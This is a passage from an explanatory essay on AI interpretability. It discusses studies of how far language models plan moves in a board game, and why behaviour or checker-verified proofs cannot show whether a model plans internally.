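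Models that searched more tended to win more. GPT-OSS-120B played at two levels of effort, and at the higher level it built larger search trees and won more games with the same weights. The searches were shallow. Their average maximum depth ranged from 1 to about 3.5 moves depending on the model, while an earlier study had estimated 4 to 6 for people. Winning was associated with considering more first moves, but not with looking further ahead once the researchers controlled for the number of first moves considered.

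Chen and colleagues then asked which parts of the tree determined the move. Suppose one move makes three in a row but allows the opponent to win immediately, while another makes only two in a row but blocks the threat. A player who judges only the position after the first move may choose to make three in a row, while a player who considers the opponent's reply will block. The researchers fitted a formula for each kind of player to the models' choices, and the short-sighted formula did better for every model they fitted. Only the short-sighted formula was right in 1,236 cases, and only the formula that used the whole tree was right in 512. The results of deleting paragraphs from the reasoning also suggested that the models relied mainly on their shallow analysis.

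So these models wrote out what looked like deep planning, but mostly chose their moves as if they had not planned deeply. Leela's forgotten puzzles are similar, because the network found the winning line but played a different move. Search in a model's text is therefore not enough to show that the search controls its decision. The models did do some real but limited planning in the tournament, since they compared several first moves and the comparison affected their choice.

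### What breadth of ability can show about a mechanism

Most of the networks that researchers have examined closely are small or old, and language models can now do far more. Ward and colleagues gave GPT-5.5 questions on mathematics, coding, factual knowledge and the use of software tools, while each Sokoban network could play only one game. Judged by behaviour alone, current models come much closer to a general planner than any other trained network discussed here.

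But a model's behaviour alone doesn't show how it works internally. Suppose a model has only a heuristic for suggesting the next step of a proof, and the suggestion is right 5% of the time. If a checker rejects every wrong step, the chance of finding a right one within 100 independent attempts is 1 − 0.95¹⁰⁰, or 99.4%. Repeating this at every step could produce a very long proof, even if the model never considers more than the next step. Part of the search would then happen through repeated writing and checking, outside any single pass through the network. A mathematician who chooses the overall approach would do another part of the search. Lean confirms that each step follows from earlier ones, however the model found it.

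A failure is just as hard to interpret. A good planner can fail if it predicts the results of experiments badly, or if each experiment takes too much time or computing power to run often. A proof checker gives a definite answer quickly, whereas a new method for training networks may need a long, noisy trial to show whether it helps. A model could therefore succeed at one task and fail at the other because of the feedback available, even if it used the same internal machinery for both. To find out whether a model plans its proofs internally, researchers would need to do what Bush and colleagues did with Sokoban: read a plan from the network's activity, change it, and check whether the proof follows the new plan.
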